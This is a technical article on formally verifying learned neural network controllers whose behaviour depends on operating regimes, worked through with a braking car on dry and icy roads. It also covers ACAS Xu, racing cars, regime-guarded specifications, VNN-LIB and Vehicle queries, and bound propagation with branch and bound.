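# Formal verification of learned controllers whose behaviour depends on operating context

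## Learned controllers, operating regimes and formal proofs

A controller is a function that turns observations of a physical system into actions on it. Examples include an aircraft autopilot and the software that applies the brakes in a self-driving car. Engineers traditionally derived controllers from the physics of the machine. Increasingly, they train a neural network instead, by trial and error in simulation or by imitation of an existing controller. The result is a list of thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell how the machine will behave by reading them. Formal verification of a learned controller is the attempt to prove that no run of a mathematical model of the machine breaks a precise requirement.

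A learned controller is harder to formally verify when the right behaviour depends on circumstances. A controller that brakes well on a dry road may brake far too late on ice. An operating regime, which many authors call a "mode", is a set of circumstances in which the physics, the requirements or both take a particular form.

### A car on two road surfaces

Suppose a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle. Its state is its distance d to the obstacle and its speed v. The controller, written π, reads both and outputs a brake command u between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking). The plant is everything the controller acts on, here the car's body, brakes and tyres, together with the road. The distance d decreases at rate v, and v decreases at rate b·u, where b is the maximum deceleration the tyres can achieve on the road surface. The controller then reads the new d and v and issues a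 new command. The controller and plant connected in this way form the closed loop.

The surface enters only through b, which is much smaller on ice than on dry asphalt. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write the closed loop as a single map, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), which takes the present state to the state one time step later. Here f is the plant's dynamics. With two surfaces there are two functions, f_dry and f_ice, so the same network produces two closed loops, and a proof about the loop on dry asphalt proves nothing about the loop on ice.

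### The hybrid automaton

A model of this car needs a discrete part (the surface) and a continuous part (distance and speed). The standard formalism for combining the two is the hybrid automaton, which Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* defines as a finite graph with a finite set of real-valued variables. The vertices are the regimes, which Henzinger calls "control modes", and the edges are the possible switches between them. Each regime has an initial condition (where a run can start), a flow condition (the differential equation the variables obey there) and an invariant (what must stay true for the system to remain in the regime). Each edge has a jump condition, which specifies when the switch can happen and what it does to the variables.

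Henzinger's first example is a thermostat. The heater may turn on once the temperature drops below 19 degrees, because the jump condition holds there, and it must turn on by 18 degrees, because the invariant of the "off" regime fails below that. The car can be modelled in the same way.

| Component | Thermostat | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes | Off, On | Dry, Ice |
| Variables | temperature x | distance d, speed v |
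| Flow | Off: ẋ = −0.1x; On: ẋ = 5 − 0.1x | Dry: ḋ = −v, v̇ = −b_dry·u; Ice: ḋ = −v, v̇ = −b_ice·u |
| Invariant | Off: x ≥ 18; On: x ≤ 22 | both regimes: d ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 |
| Jumps | Off to On if x < 19; On to Off if x > 21 | either way at any time; d and v keep their values |

A run of the car ends when it stops or reaches the obstacle. The last row shows the main difference between the two machines. Temperature triggers the thermostat's switches, but d and v don't determine when the tyres meet ice, so the car's edges carry no condition and the model allows a switch at any moment. This is deliberately pessimistic, so that a proof about this automaton covers every pattern of dry and icy patches. An engineer with a map of the ice could write the patches into the jump conditions and would have less to prove.

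Safety now depends on the reachable set, the set of states that runs can visit. Henzinger's reachability problem is to decide whether some run from an initial state ever enters a given regime. If we add a regime called Crash, which the car enters when d reaches 0 while v is still positive, the car is safe exactly when no run enters Crash. An algorithm can always decide such questions for some classes of hybrid automata but not for others, and most of Henzinger's paper is about which classes are decidable.

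The definition does not yet include sensors. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) add an observation function h, which maps the full state z, including the regime, to the sensor readings. The controller acts only on h(z). If h returns the full state, the controller receives the regime too, but h usually returns less than that.

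### What a regime changes

A regime can change the dynamics, as ice does for the car. It can also change the requirement. A specification can require the car to stop before the obstacle on a dry road but set a weaker requirement on ice, where stopping in time may be physically impossible. Sensor readings can change too, since an icy road may look different in camera images.

These need not change together. Ivanov and his co-authors model the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car, with five regimes that correspond to the shape of the track segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. The car obeys the same equations of motion in all five. Only the walls differ, and they determine which positions count as a crash and what distances the car's LiDAR (a laser rangefinder with 1,081 rays) measures. The braking car is nearly the opposite case. If ice changes only b, and the sensors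 measure only d and v, the readings on the two surfaces are the same until the car first brakes, so no amount of training can teach a controller to tell the surfaces apart before then.

### Three ways to build context into a controller

The most transparent design is a bank of networks, one per regime, with a selector that chooses among them. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises turns. Its designers first computed a lookup table and then compressed it by a factor of 1,000 into neural networks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the resulting 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The system selects a network by looking up two quantities that it takes as given, the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation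 (nine values). In the racing car of Ivanov and colleagues, the selector is itself a trained network, which they call a mode predictor. It estimates the regime q from an observation o, and the car then applies the network π_q to the same o. Their proof does not assume that the estimate is right.

A second design feeds the regime into a single network as an extra input. A controller of any kind can take the same input. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) defines its racing-car controller as a function, and one of the inputs comes from an "oracle" that detects the current track segment. The conclusion that the car gets safely through any sequence of segments assumes that the learned perception component behaves perfectly.

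A network may instead receive no label and have to infer the regime from its observations. In *Case Study* (2019), also about the F1/10 car, one network turns LiDAR measurements directly into steering commands at constant throttle, on a square track of hallways with right-angled turns. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) covers a robot with the same kind of controller. Laser scans show walls, so the current observation can be enough in these settings. It is not enough for the car on ice, whose network would need memory to compare the braking it commanded with the slowing that followed.

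Ivanov and his co-authors found it significantly harder to train a single network for an example track than to train a bank with one network per segment. Smaller networks are also easier to verify. Mathematically, though, the two designs are similar. A bank with a lookup selector computes a function of regime and observation, as does a single network with a regime input. If the selector is learned, the bank computes a function of observations alone, as does a single network without a regime label. The important questions for a proof are where the regime signal comes from and whether anyone has shown it to be correct.

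### Properties of the network and properties of the loop

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two verification problems. The input-output problem is to determine whether the network alone produces an output u = π(y) that satisfies a condition ψ for every observation y that satisfies a condition ξ. The closed-loop problem is to determine whether, with the network and plant running together, the state x(t) satisfies ψ at all times t ≥ 0 for every initial state that satisfies ξ.

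For the car, an input-output property might be "if the obstacle is near and the speed is high, the brake command is close to 1". The closed-loop property is "the car never hits the obstacle". Neither implies the other. A network can satisfy the input-output property and still hit the obstacle on ice, where braking hard at short distance is too late. A network can also violate that property and be safe, because it always brakes gently and early and never gets near the obstacle at speed. If a network takes no regime input, its input-output properties are the same on the dry road and on ice, and the surface affects only the closed-loop behaviour.

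ACAS Xu shows how different checking a controller's commands can be from checking that the aircraft stays safe. Researchers had spent years checking properties such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and closing, the system commands a turn". When Bak and Tran included the aircraft's motion in the analysis, they found scenarios that end in collision. In one, the protected aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's straight path when the system turns it back into it.

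The research community also makes this division. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) points to VNN-COMP, a competition for networks on their own, and to a separate category of the ARCH-COMP competition for control systems whose specification concerns the states of the plant.

### What a proof adds to testing

Sun and colleagues sort the ways of checking a network into testing, falsification and formal verification. Testing runs many cases chosen to exercise as much of the network as possible, while falsification searches for a run in which the whole system breaks its specification. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, likewise separates sampling-based failure analysis from formal methods. Testing and falsification can find failures but cannot show that none remain.

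How much simulation misses depends on how rare the failures are, and the ACAS Xu study has unusually good figures on this. An earlier evaluation of the networks had simulated 1.5 million encounters. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size for aircraft at the same altitude and another hundred for aircraft closing vertically. The same-altitude batches averaged 17.07 collisions. The vertical ones averaged 0.07, so at least 93 of the hundred found no collisions, even though the system does collide. Bak and Tran's own method, which works backwards from the collision states, usually found a collision in under a minute. In one, the protected aircraft was flying at 964.1 feet per second, whereas no collision in the 150 million vertical simulations had involved a speed above 343.

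The same method can also prove that collisions are impossible under stated assumptions, which simulation cannot. It proved that no collision occurs when the protected aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof applies only to a model in which the system rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before running the networks, the intruder flies a straight course, the sensors are noiseless and every advisory is obeyed instantly.

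A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Bak and Tran prove a version of each for their backward search. If the search finds no route from a starting state to a collision, the rounded system is safe. If one keeps refining the grid, the search must eventually either prove the rounded system safe or find a real collision in the original system. A safety proof for the rounded system does not carry over to the original one.

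Soundness matters more than completeness, because an incomplete tool wastes time but an unsound one can produce false proofs. The scoring rule in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reflects this. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for a timeout or an "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. An "unknown" is not evidence of danger, and often means only that the tool's approximation was too coarse.

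### Two families of tools

One family of tools uses constraint solving. The tool encodes the network as equations and inequalities, adds the condition on the inputs and the negation of the desired condition on the outputs, and uses a solver to search for values that satisfy them all. Such values are a counterexample; if none exist, the property holds. This method suits networks of ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, y). Each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so the network is piecewise linear, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Ivanov and colleagues wrote in 2018 that these solvers could in practice handle several layers of a few hundred neurons, and that the encodings do not extend easily to a plant with nonlinear dynamics.

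The other family computes with sets. Given a region of inputs, the tool computes a region that is certain to contain every output. If the output region contains nothing unsafe, this proves that the input region is safe. Otherwise, the tool splits the input region into parts and tries again; Li and colleagues process tens of thousands of these parts at once on a graphics processor. Repeating the computation at each step of the closed loop encloses the reachable set, but the enclosure grows looser with every step, so long runs are hard to verify. Verisig instead converts a network of sigmoid neurons (smooth S-shaped functions) into a hybrid automaton with one more regime than the network has layers, joins it to the plant's automaton, and passes the result to an existing reachability tool.

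The strongest current tools mix the two. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2025, combines bounds with splitting and calls an exact optimiser for smaller networks. NeuralSAT, which came second, builds bound computation into the architecture of a logic solver.

One way to verify runs of unlimited length without following the system step by step is to find a certificate. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, explains a certificate as a function on the states whose existence implies the requirement, such as an energy that decreases along every run and so forces the system to settle. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer also cover runs of unlimited length, by combining network verifiers with existing safety proofs from control theory.

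For the car on two surfaces, the first question is whether the closed loop meets the dry-road specification under f_dry and the icy-road specification under f_ice. The second is which of those guarantees still hold if the controller gets no reliable signal of which surface it is on.

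## Writing a separate specification for each regime

A specification for a controller that works in several regimes joins one conditional requirement per regime with "and":

(if q₁ is active, then φ₁) and (if q₂ is active, then φ₂) and … and (if qₙ is active, then φₙ).

Each clause has a guard, the condition "q is active", and a property φ_q that must hold while the guard is true. When the guard is false, the implication is true regardless of φ_q, so each clause constrains the controller only in its own regime. A conjunction of these clauses is called a regime-guarded specification.

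The guard "the road is icy" is ambiguous. It may refer to an input flag s, which is 0 for dry and 1 for ice, so that the guard is s = 1. The clause is then an input-output property, which a verifier can check on the network alone. But if a faulty sensor sends s = 0 on an icy road, the network can command full braking and still satisfy every clause.

The guard may instead refer to the physical state, as when a map marks ice between two positions on the road. The controller can determine this regime from an accurate position estimate. Or the guard may refer to a fact the controller never observes, such as the friction of the road under the tyres. This is usually the reading people care about, and it is the hardest to verify because the guard is not a function of the network's inputs. If two roads with different friction produce the same input, the network has to satisfy both clauses with the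 same command.

*Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) uses a model by Parnas and Madey that separates monitored quantities, which exist in the environment, from input data items, which the sensors deliver. A system requirement relates the monitored quantities to the quantities the system controls, while a software requirement relates the sensor data to the software's outputs. The paper defines modes in terms of the monitored quantities. Under that convention, "ice" means that the road is icy, whatever the sensor reports, so the engineer must argue separately that the sensor detects ice correctly.

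### The braking requirements

From here on, u is the deceleration the controller commands, in m/s², and no longer a fraction of full braking. The car travels at v = 10 m/s and the obstacle is d metres ahead.

On a dry road the tyres can deliver up to 8 m/s², and the car must stop before the obstacle. A car travelling at speed v with constant deceleration u stops after v²/(2u) metres, so it stops within the distance d to the obstacle if u ≥ v²/(2d). The car also stops in time if the controller chooses a new u at every step that satisfies the inequality for the current v and d. While the car covers x metres, v² falls by 2ux, which is at least v²·x/d. So v² shrinks at least in proportion to the remaining distance, and the required deceleration never grows.

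On ice the requirement is u ≤ 2, so that the wheels do not lock and the car can steer round the obstacle. The whole specification is

(dry → u ≥ v²/(2d)) and (ice → u ≤ 2).

| Distance at 10 m/s | Dry road requires | Ice requires | Can one command satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | u ≥ 1.25 | u ≤ 2 | yes |
| 25 m | u ≥ 2 | u ≤ 2 | only u = 2 |
| 10 m | u ≥ 5 | u ≤ 2 | no |
| 6.25 m | u ≥ 8 | u ≤ 2 | no |
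| 5 m | u ≥ 10, more than the tyres can deliver | u ≤ 2 | no |

The last row shows that the dry clause is useless below 6.25 metres, where no controller can stop the car. A network that never brakes on ice satisfies the ice clause even if the car drives straight into the obstacle, because the formula limits braking but does not require the steering that was the reason for the limit.

### Defects that a solver can find before any network exists

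A gap is a situation in which no guard holds. Suppose engineers define the regimes by b, the greatest deceleration the road allows, with "dry" for b ≥ 7 and "ice" for b ≤ 3. On a wet road with b = 5, both guards are false, so every clause is true and any command satisfies the specification. To find gaps, an engineer gives a solver the possible range of b and the negation of every guard. Any solution, such as b = 5, is an uncovered case. If there is no solution, the guards joined by "or" are true throughout the range. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, an experience report on a prototype checker, describes the analysis as deciding whether large Boolean expressions are tautologies.

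Even serious specifications sometimes have gaps. The original requirements for the A-7 aircraft's flight software included a group of weapons modes that was undefined when the crew had allocated no weapon. Heitmeyer and her co-authors recount that a later version of the model added a mode called "None" for this case.

Overlaps are harder to judge, because two guards can hold together harmlessly. If "dry" means b ≥ 3 and "ice" means b ≤ 4, a road with b = 3.5 is both, and at 40 metres a command of 1.5 satisfies both clauses. The clauses conflict only when both guards hold and no command u satisfies both requirements. Checking for this puts a "for all u" inside the query, which some solvers cannot handle, but here algebra removes it. A suitable u exists exactly when v²/(2d) ≤ 2, so the engineer can search for a case where both guards hold and v² > 4d. At 10 m/s, this inequality holds for every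 distance below 25 metres.

*Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements* (Menghi, Balai and colleagues, 2024) automates both checks for if-then tables in the engineering tool Simulink. In its example table, one row requires the speed to rise whenever the throttle is positive, and another requires it to fall below 160 km/h whenever the previous speed was exactly 160. The table is inconsistent because a positive throttle at 160 triggers both rows, and no speed can satisfy them. It is also incomplete, since a throttle of zero at any other speed triggers no row.

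Rows that refer to earlier values make the checks much harder, and Menghi and colleagues show that the general problem is undecidable. They tried their checker on 160 tables with a two-hour limit. Given a large enough search bound, it determined whether each table was complete. It also detected the inconsistent tables but could not confirm that the others were consistent, so its failure to find a conflict is weak evidence that none exists.

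A vacuous guard is the most dangerous defect because it produces a proof. For example, if the network's flag takes the values 0 and 1 but the specification encodes ice as 2, no permitted input makes the guard true. The ice clause then has no counterexample, and a sound verifier will report it as proved for every network. One extra query, with the input ranges and the guard but without φ_q, can detect this defect. If the query has no solution, the guard is vacuous. Vuotto (2018), in *Consistency Checking of Functional Requirements*, asks more generally whether a satisfiable formula is satisfiable "in a meaningful way". Vuotto also wants a checker to return the smallest set of conflicting requirements, which matters once a specification has dozens of clauses.

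The clauses can still conflict just after a switch. The car is 10 metres from the obstacle, braking at 5 m/s² on a dry road, when it reaches ice. The ice clause applies at once and requires u ≤ 2. If the brakes can change the deceleration by at most 1 m/s² per control step, the car needs three steps to comply, so correct braking on the dry road makes a violation on the ice unavoidable. To find such cases, the engineer gives the solver two consecutive steps with different regimes and has it search for a command that satisfies the old clause but cannot be changed in one step to any command that satisfies the new one.

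These checks are tedious, so they are worth automating. After two independent teams had reviewed the requirements of a medium-sized Navy application, Heitmeyer and colleagues ran their checker on them and still found missing cases and cases with more than one prescribed outcome.

### Grace periods, priorities and contracts

A grace period delays the new requirement. The tables that Menghi and his co-authors study have an optional duration column, which gives how long a condition must hold before its requirement applies. With half a second in that column, the ice clause becomes "if the road has been icy for at least 0.5 s, then u ≤ 2".

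Delaying the guard removes the impossible demand but leaves braking unconstrained for half a second, in which a car at 10 m/s can travel 5 metres. The engineer should therefore add an interim rule, for instance that u must not rise. The delay also relies on the dwell time, the shortest time the system stays in a regime before switching. If every icy patch lasts less than half a second, the delayed guard never becomes true and the clause is vacuous.

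Deadlines can also conflict. *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency* (Jéron, Markey and colleagues, 2020) studies requirements in which a trigger must lead to an action within a given delay. Suppose the car must begin a full second of u ≤ 2 within 0.5 s of reaching ice, and a full second of u ≥ v²/(2d) within 0.5 s of reaching dry road. Ten metres from the obstacle, it crosses a strip of ice in 0.2 s. When it returns to dry road, it has broken neither rule but is bound to break one, because the two one-second periods must overlap and no command satisfies both rules at once.

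Jéron and colleagues call a set of requirements rt-consistent if every run that has not yet broken a requirement can continue without breaking one. They turn each requirement into a timed automaton (a finite state machine with clocks), combine the automata, and search for a state that is not yet an error but leads inevitably to one. The combined automaton quickly becomes enormous, so their algorithms start with a small batch of requirements and add another only when checking a suspected conflict against the full set shows that it is not real. The car's conflict disappears if the return to dry road cancels the ice obligation, or if the specification assumes a dwell time of at least 1.5 s.

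An engineer can remove an overlap between clauses by giving one priority. If ice comes first, the guard "dry" becomes "dry and not ice", and the two clauses can no longer apply together. A final "otherwise" clause with a cautious requirement covers any case the other guards miss. A solver cannot choose the order of priority, because a person has to decide which failure is worse. On a road with b = 3.5, for example, putting ice first preserves steering but gives up the requirement to stop.

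An assume-guarantee contract divides a requirement into what the system may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. The dry-road contract could assume v² ≤ 16d when the regime begins, which means that full braking can still stop the car in time, and guarantee that the car stops before the obstacle. The ice clause does not ensure that this assumption holds. It allows no braking, so the car can be 6 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s when the ice ends, where v² is 100 and 16d is only 96. The ice regime must guarantee either that v² ≤ 16d on exit or that the car has already steered clear. The racing-car proof by Ivanov and colleagues links track segments with hand-over conditions of this kind. The assumption has to be checked, because if it is false, the controller satisfies the dry-road contract even when the car hits the obstacle.

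### The requirements as a solver query

VNN-LIB is the standard language for queries to neural network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, read each query as the description of a counterexample, so the writer must negate the specification, and the "and" between the regimes becomes an "or". For a network with inputs d, v and s and output u, the query looks like this, after a line that gives the version:

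```
(declare-network brake
  (declare-input X real [1,3])     ; d, v, s
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))   ; u

(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 6.25) (<= X[0,0] 100.0)))
(assert (== X[0,1] 10.0))
(assert (or
  (and (== X[0,2] 0.0) (< (* 2.0 X[0,0] Y[0,0]) 100.0))
  (and (== X[0,2] 1.0) (> Y[0,0] 2.0))))
```

The last assertion describes a network that brakes too little on a dry road or too much on ice. If the writer keeps the "and" by mistake, the query requires a flag to be 0 and 1 at once, so it has no solution for any network and the solver reports success.

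*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the language a formal grammar and a precise meaning, and allows several networks in one query, so an engineer can declare a whole bank of controllers. The type "real" in the example lets the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers, even though the network will run in rounded arithmetic. Roy and colleagues warn that the result may then be unsound. The query also multiplies an input by an output, which some solvers might not support. An engineer can avoid the product by splitting the distances into bands. Between 12.5 and 15 metres, for example, u ≥ 4 is always enough.

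Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the competition's regular track came with a version in the new language, although tools fell back on the old language when a benchmark used constructs they did not support. The competition also stopped accepting counterexamples whose inputs satisfy the query only approximately, which matters for regime flags because a flag of 0.0001 does not correspond to any regime.

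Copies of a controller can be verified together to compare its behaviour across regimes. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, formalise a fairness property that requires a network to give the same classification whatever the value of one sensitive input. They check it by joining copies of the network to small hand-built networks, which generate the inputs to compare and test the outputs. Replacing the sensitive input with the regime flag would show whether a controller ignores the flag. A braking controller that ignores it cannot satisfy both clauses below 25 metres.

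A VNN-LIB query can specify a regime only as a condition on the network's inputs or the values it computes. It cannot express time, a switch between regimes, or a road surface that the inputs don't represent.

### Temporal logic and higher-level languages

Temporal logic describes whole runs. Write G for "at all times", F≤0.5 for "at some moment within the next 0.5 s", and A W B for "A holds until B does, or for ever if B never does". The ice requirement with a deadline is then

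G (ice begins → F≤0.5 ((u ≤ 2) W not ice)).

Whenever the car reaches ice, its braking command u must fall to 2 m/s² or less within half a second and stay there until the ice ends. The requirement ends as soon as the road is dry, so the deadlines do not conflict. The dry-road formula has the same structure, with u ≥ v²/(2d) in place of u ≤ 2.

Here "ice" can mean the true surface, whether or not any sensor detects it. This is useful but can mislead, because the formula doesn't show whether the controller has the information it needs. The formula is also a closed-loop property, so a tool needs a model of the car and of how the surface can change. For engineers who find such formulas hard to read, Jéron and his co-authors use a fixed pattern of trigger, delay and action, which is easier to understand but less expressive.

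Higher-level languages spare the writer the negation. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe two, CAISAR and Vehicle. In the style of Vehicle, the braking specification could read:

```
@network
brake : Tensor Rat [3] -> Tensor Rat [1]

scale : Tensor Rat [3]
scale = [100, 40, 1]

command : Tensor Rat [3] -> Rat
command x = brake (foreach i . x ! i / scale ! i) ! 0

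@property
regimes : Bool
regimes = forall x .
  (6.25 <= x ! 0 <= 100 and x ! 1 == 10) =>
    ((x ! 2 == 0 => 2 * (x ! 0) * (command x) >= 100) and
     (x ! 2 == 1 => command x <= 2))
```

The implications are written the way the engineer thinks of them, one per regime. The definition of "command" converts the problem's physical quantities into the numbers the network takes as input, which are distance as a fraction of 100 metres and speed as a fraction of 40 m/s. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between these quantities and the network's inputs the embedding gap. In a VNN-LIB query, the writer would have to convert every bound by hand, and a mistake could easily create a vacuous guard.

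CAISAR can send one specification to many solvers. Vehicle connects to fewer, but it can pass a proved property of the network to the proof assistant Agda for use in a proof about a larger system. That property only concerns what the network computes from given inputs, so the larger proof has to account for a deadline after a switch between regimes, or a surface the network cannot sense.

### A highway specification and its simulator

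Differential dynamic logic can express a controller's rules and a car's motion in a single formula. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of the program α, which can contain both if-statements and differential equations. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies this logic to a case study set for the ABZ 2025 conference, in which a neural network drives a car on a highway. The organisers supplied a written specification and a simulator, highway-env.

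Prebet and his co-authors modelled a single lane with one other car, ahead or behind, and proved a separate safety condition for each case. The guards compare the two cars' positions, so they refer to the physical state, and they leave no gap or conflicting overlap. Cars in one lane cannot pass each other, so the system never switches between cases and the two proofs are independent. The required fallback is to brake if the other car is ahead and to accelerate if it is behind.

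The condition for driving behind another car compares where the two cars would stop if both braked, using the same stopping distance v²/(2u) as the running example. It assumes the worst case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as a car can and the controlled car has only the weakest braking that the specification guarantees. A correction covers the distance the controlled car travels before its controller next runs, at most T seconds later. For the car at 10 m/s with 8 m/s² available and T = 0.5 s, stopping takes 6.25 metres and the delay adds 5, so it may coast as long as the obstacle is more than 11.25 metres away. The simpler rule u ≥ v²/(2d) is sufficient for safety but far from necessary, since it already requires braking at 2.5 m/s² when the obstacle is 20 metres away.

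The proofs cover trips of any length and leave quantities such as T and the braking limits as symbols. They exclude starting states in which a crash is already unavoidable. Prebet and colleagues used the proofs to derive a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, which they could then try to verify.

In the written specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator configuration that the supplied networks used, it lowers a target speed by one notch, and a second controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. At 10 m/s with a target of 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15, and the car speeds up. A network could therefore obey "if the car ahead is close, brake" and still accelerate into the car ahead. Finding this mismatch took a manual analysis. A solver given only the specification could not have found it, because the specification was consistent with itself.

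A second mismatch was in braking power. The specification allows the available deceleration to vary between a minimum and a maximum, but the simulator always delivers the maximum, so a network trained in it learns to rely on braking power it may not have. The cars in front also rarely braked hard during training.

Prebet and his co-authors trained a new network whose "brake" action actually slows the car. Their verifier found 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs in 3.6 hours. They simulated one representative input from each region, which led to 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. They then trained a smaller network in traffic where cars braked hard more often. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs behind a braking car, but the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions, and their representative inputs led to 8,713 crashes under the same kind of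 braking.

The simulator's coarse time steps caused a few of the crashes. In 40 of the braking cases and 181 of those in ordinary traffic, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which the proof rules out. With finer steps, the emergency stop prevented a crash in all of these cases, but the network's own command still caused one in almost all of them. Prebet and his co-authors treated the written specification as correct throughout and the simulator as wrong. They concede that sometimes the specification is wrong and the simulator is right, and that other projects may have no document to show which is correct.

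## Checking the network against each regime's specification

A neural network verifier can check a regime-guarded specification one clause at a time. For the clause "if the road is dry, then u ≥ v²/(2d)", the engineer fixes the network's regime input at its value for a dry road, gives a range for every other input, and negates the requirement. The verifier then either finds a counterexample, an input in those ranges with u < v²/(2d), or proves that none exists.

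Alpha-beta-CROWN usually checks a network against a specification in three stages, as described by Li and colleagues. It first searches for a counterexample by starting from many inputs and adjusting each one to bring the output closer to a violation. If that fails, it computes bounds on the output over the whole input region, which may be enough to prove that the specification holds. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the region into parts, bounds the output on each, and keeps looking for counterexamples. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

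The tool accepts only boxes as input regions, with a separate lower and upper limit for each input. A guard such as v² > 4d doesn't describe a box, but the engineer can enclose the guarded region in one and have the tool prove that, at every point in the box, either the guard is false or the requirement holds.

### A braking network worked by hand

Let x = v²/(2d), the deceleration the car needs in order to stop in time. At 10 m/s, distances between 12.5 and 25 metres put x between 4 and 2. Take a network with a single ReLU neuron,

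u = ReLU(x − 10c) + 2c,

where c is the regime input, 0 for dry and 1 for ice. The specification requires u ≥ x on a dry road and u ≤ 2 on ice.

With c = 1, the neuron's input x − 10 lies between −8 and −6, so the neuron outputs 0 and u is exactly 2. This proves the ice clause.

With c = 0, the neuron's input is x, which is positive, so u lies between 2 and 4. This range does not prove u ≥ x, because the requirement x also lies between 2 and 4, and the two ranges taken separately allow u to be 2 when x is 4. The proof instead bounds the difference u − x. The neuron passes x through unchanged, so u − x is 0 for every x, and the dry clause holds too.

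Some query formats don't allow a single condition to involve both inputs and outputs. In that case, the engineer can add a connection that carries the input x to the end of the network and a final layer that does the subtraction. Kaulen and colleagues include a benchmark built this way for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft.

Suppose the engineer leaves c free between 0 and 1. The simplest method, interval propagation, computes a range for each quantity from the ranges of its inputs. The neuron's input lies between 2 − 10 = −8 and 4 − 0 = 4, its output between 0 and 4, and 2c between 0 and 2, so u lies between 0 and 6. The true range is 0.4 to 4. The upper bound of 6 is too high because it uses c = 0 in the first term and c = 1 in the second.

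Tighter bounds would not make the proof succeed, because the clauses fail for some intermediate values of c. At c = 0.5, the neuron's input is negative for every x, and u is 1. The ice clause still holds, but on a dry road the car needs a deceleration of at least 2. If c comes from an estimator that outputs 0.5 when it cannot decide, the car brakes more weakly than it would in either regime. For small c, the command is x − 8c, so even slight doubt that the road is dry makes the dry clause fail. The ice clause holds for every x in the range as long as c is at least 0.25.

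### Tighter bounds and splitting

Linear bound propagation, which alpha-beta-CROWN uses, bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the network's inputs. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input y lies between l and m. If l is at least 0, the output is y. If m is at most 0, the output is 0. If the range crosses zero, the output lies below the line that joins 0 at y = l to m at y = m, and above αy for any slope α between 0 and 1. The tool can adjust α to tighten the resulting bounds.

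In the braking network with c free, y lies between −8 and 4, so the upper line is (y + 8)/3. Substituting y = x − 10c and adding 2c gives u ≤ (x − 4c + 8)/3, which is at most 4. The lower line with α = 0.2 gives u ≥ 0.2x, which is at least 0.4. These bounds are exact because the two terms in c are combined before numbers are substituted. Bounds for larger networks are rarely exact, since each neuron whose input range crosses zero adds some error.

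Branch and bound reduces this error by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the ice clause holds for every estimate c between 0.3 and 1. Interval propagation gives u ≤ 3. Linear bounds give u ≤ (x + 8c + 8)/9, which can reach 2.22, still above the limit of 2. Splitting the range at c = 0.65 is enough to prove the clause. The neuron is always off when c is above 0.65, so u = 2c ≤ 2, and the linear bound falls to 1.66 when c is below 0.65.

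To choose which input to split, the tool multiplies each input's width by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and picks the input with the largest product. Li and colleagues describe this rule, which usually works better than the simplest one, splitting the input with the widest range. Here the product is about 0.62 for c and 0.22 for x, so the tool splits c and finishes. Splitting x, the widest input, would leave one half with a bound of 2.125, and the tool would have to split again.

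A network with thousands of inputs has too many ranges to split this way. Tools can split on neurons instead, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. A good verifier avoids most of the exponentially many combinations by using the bounds to show that many neurons are always on or always off for the inputs being checked.

### Banks, regime inputs and learned gates

A bank of networks needs one query per network, with the property for that network's regime. Some networks may need no query. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 small networks because small networks run faster than one large one. They left five out of their analysis because the training data for those networks contained the same advice throughout, so a constant could replace each one.

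A single network with a discrete regime input needs one query per value of that input. Fixing the value makes its contribution to the first layer a constant, which the verifier can add to the layer's biases. This is equivalent to checking a bank of networks that differ only in their first-layer biases. The regime input should not range over an interval if only the endpoints are meaningful, because the verifier may report a counterexample at a value such as c = 0.5, which corresponds to no regime. But if the input is a physical quantity such as friction, every value in the range is a possible regime, and branch and bound has to cover them all.

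With a learned gate, the selector can be wrong, so the query has to include the selector as well. For each true regime q and each selected regime k, the verifier looks for an observation that satisfies three conditions:

- regime q can produce it,
- the selector assigns it to regime k,
- the command from network k violates φ_q.

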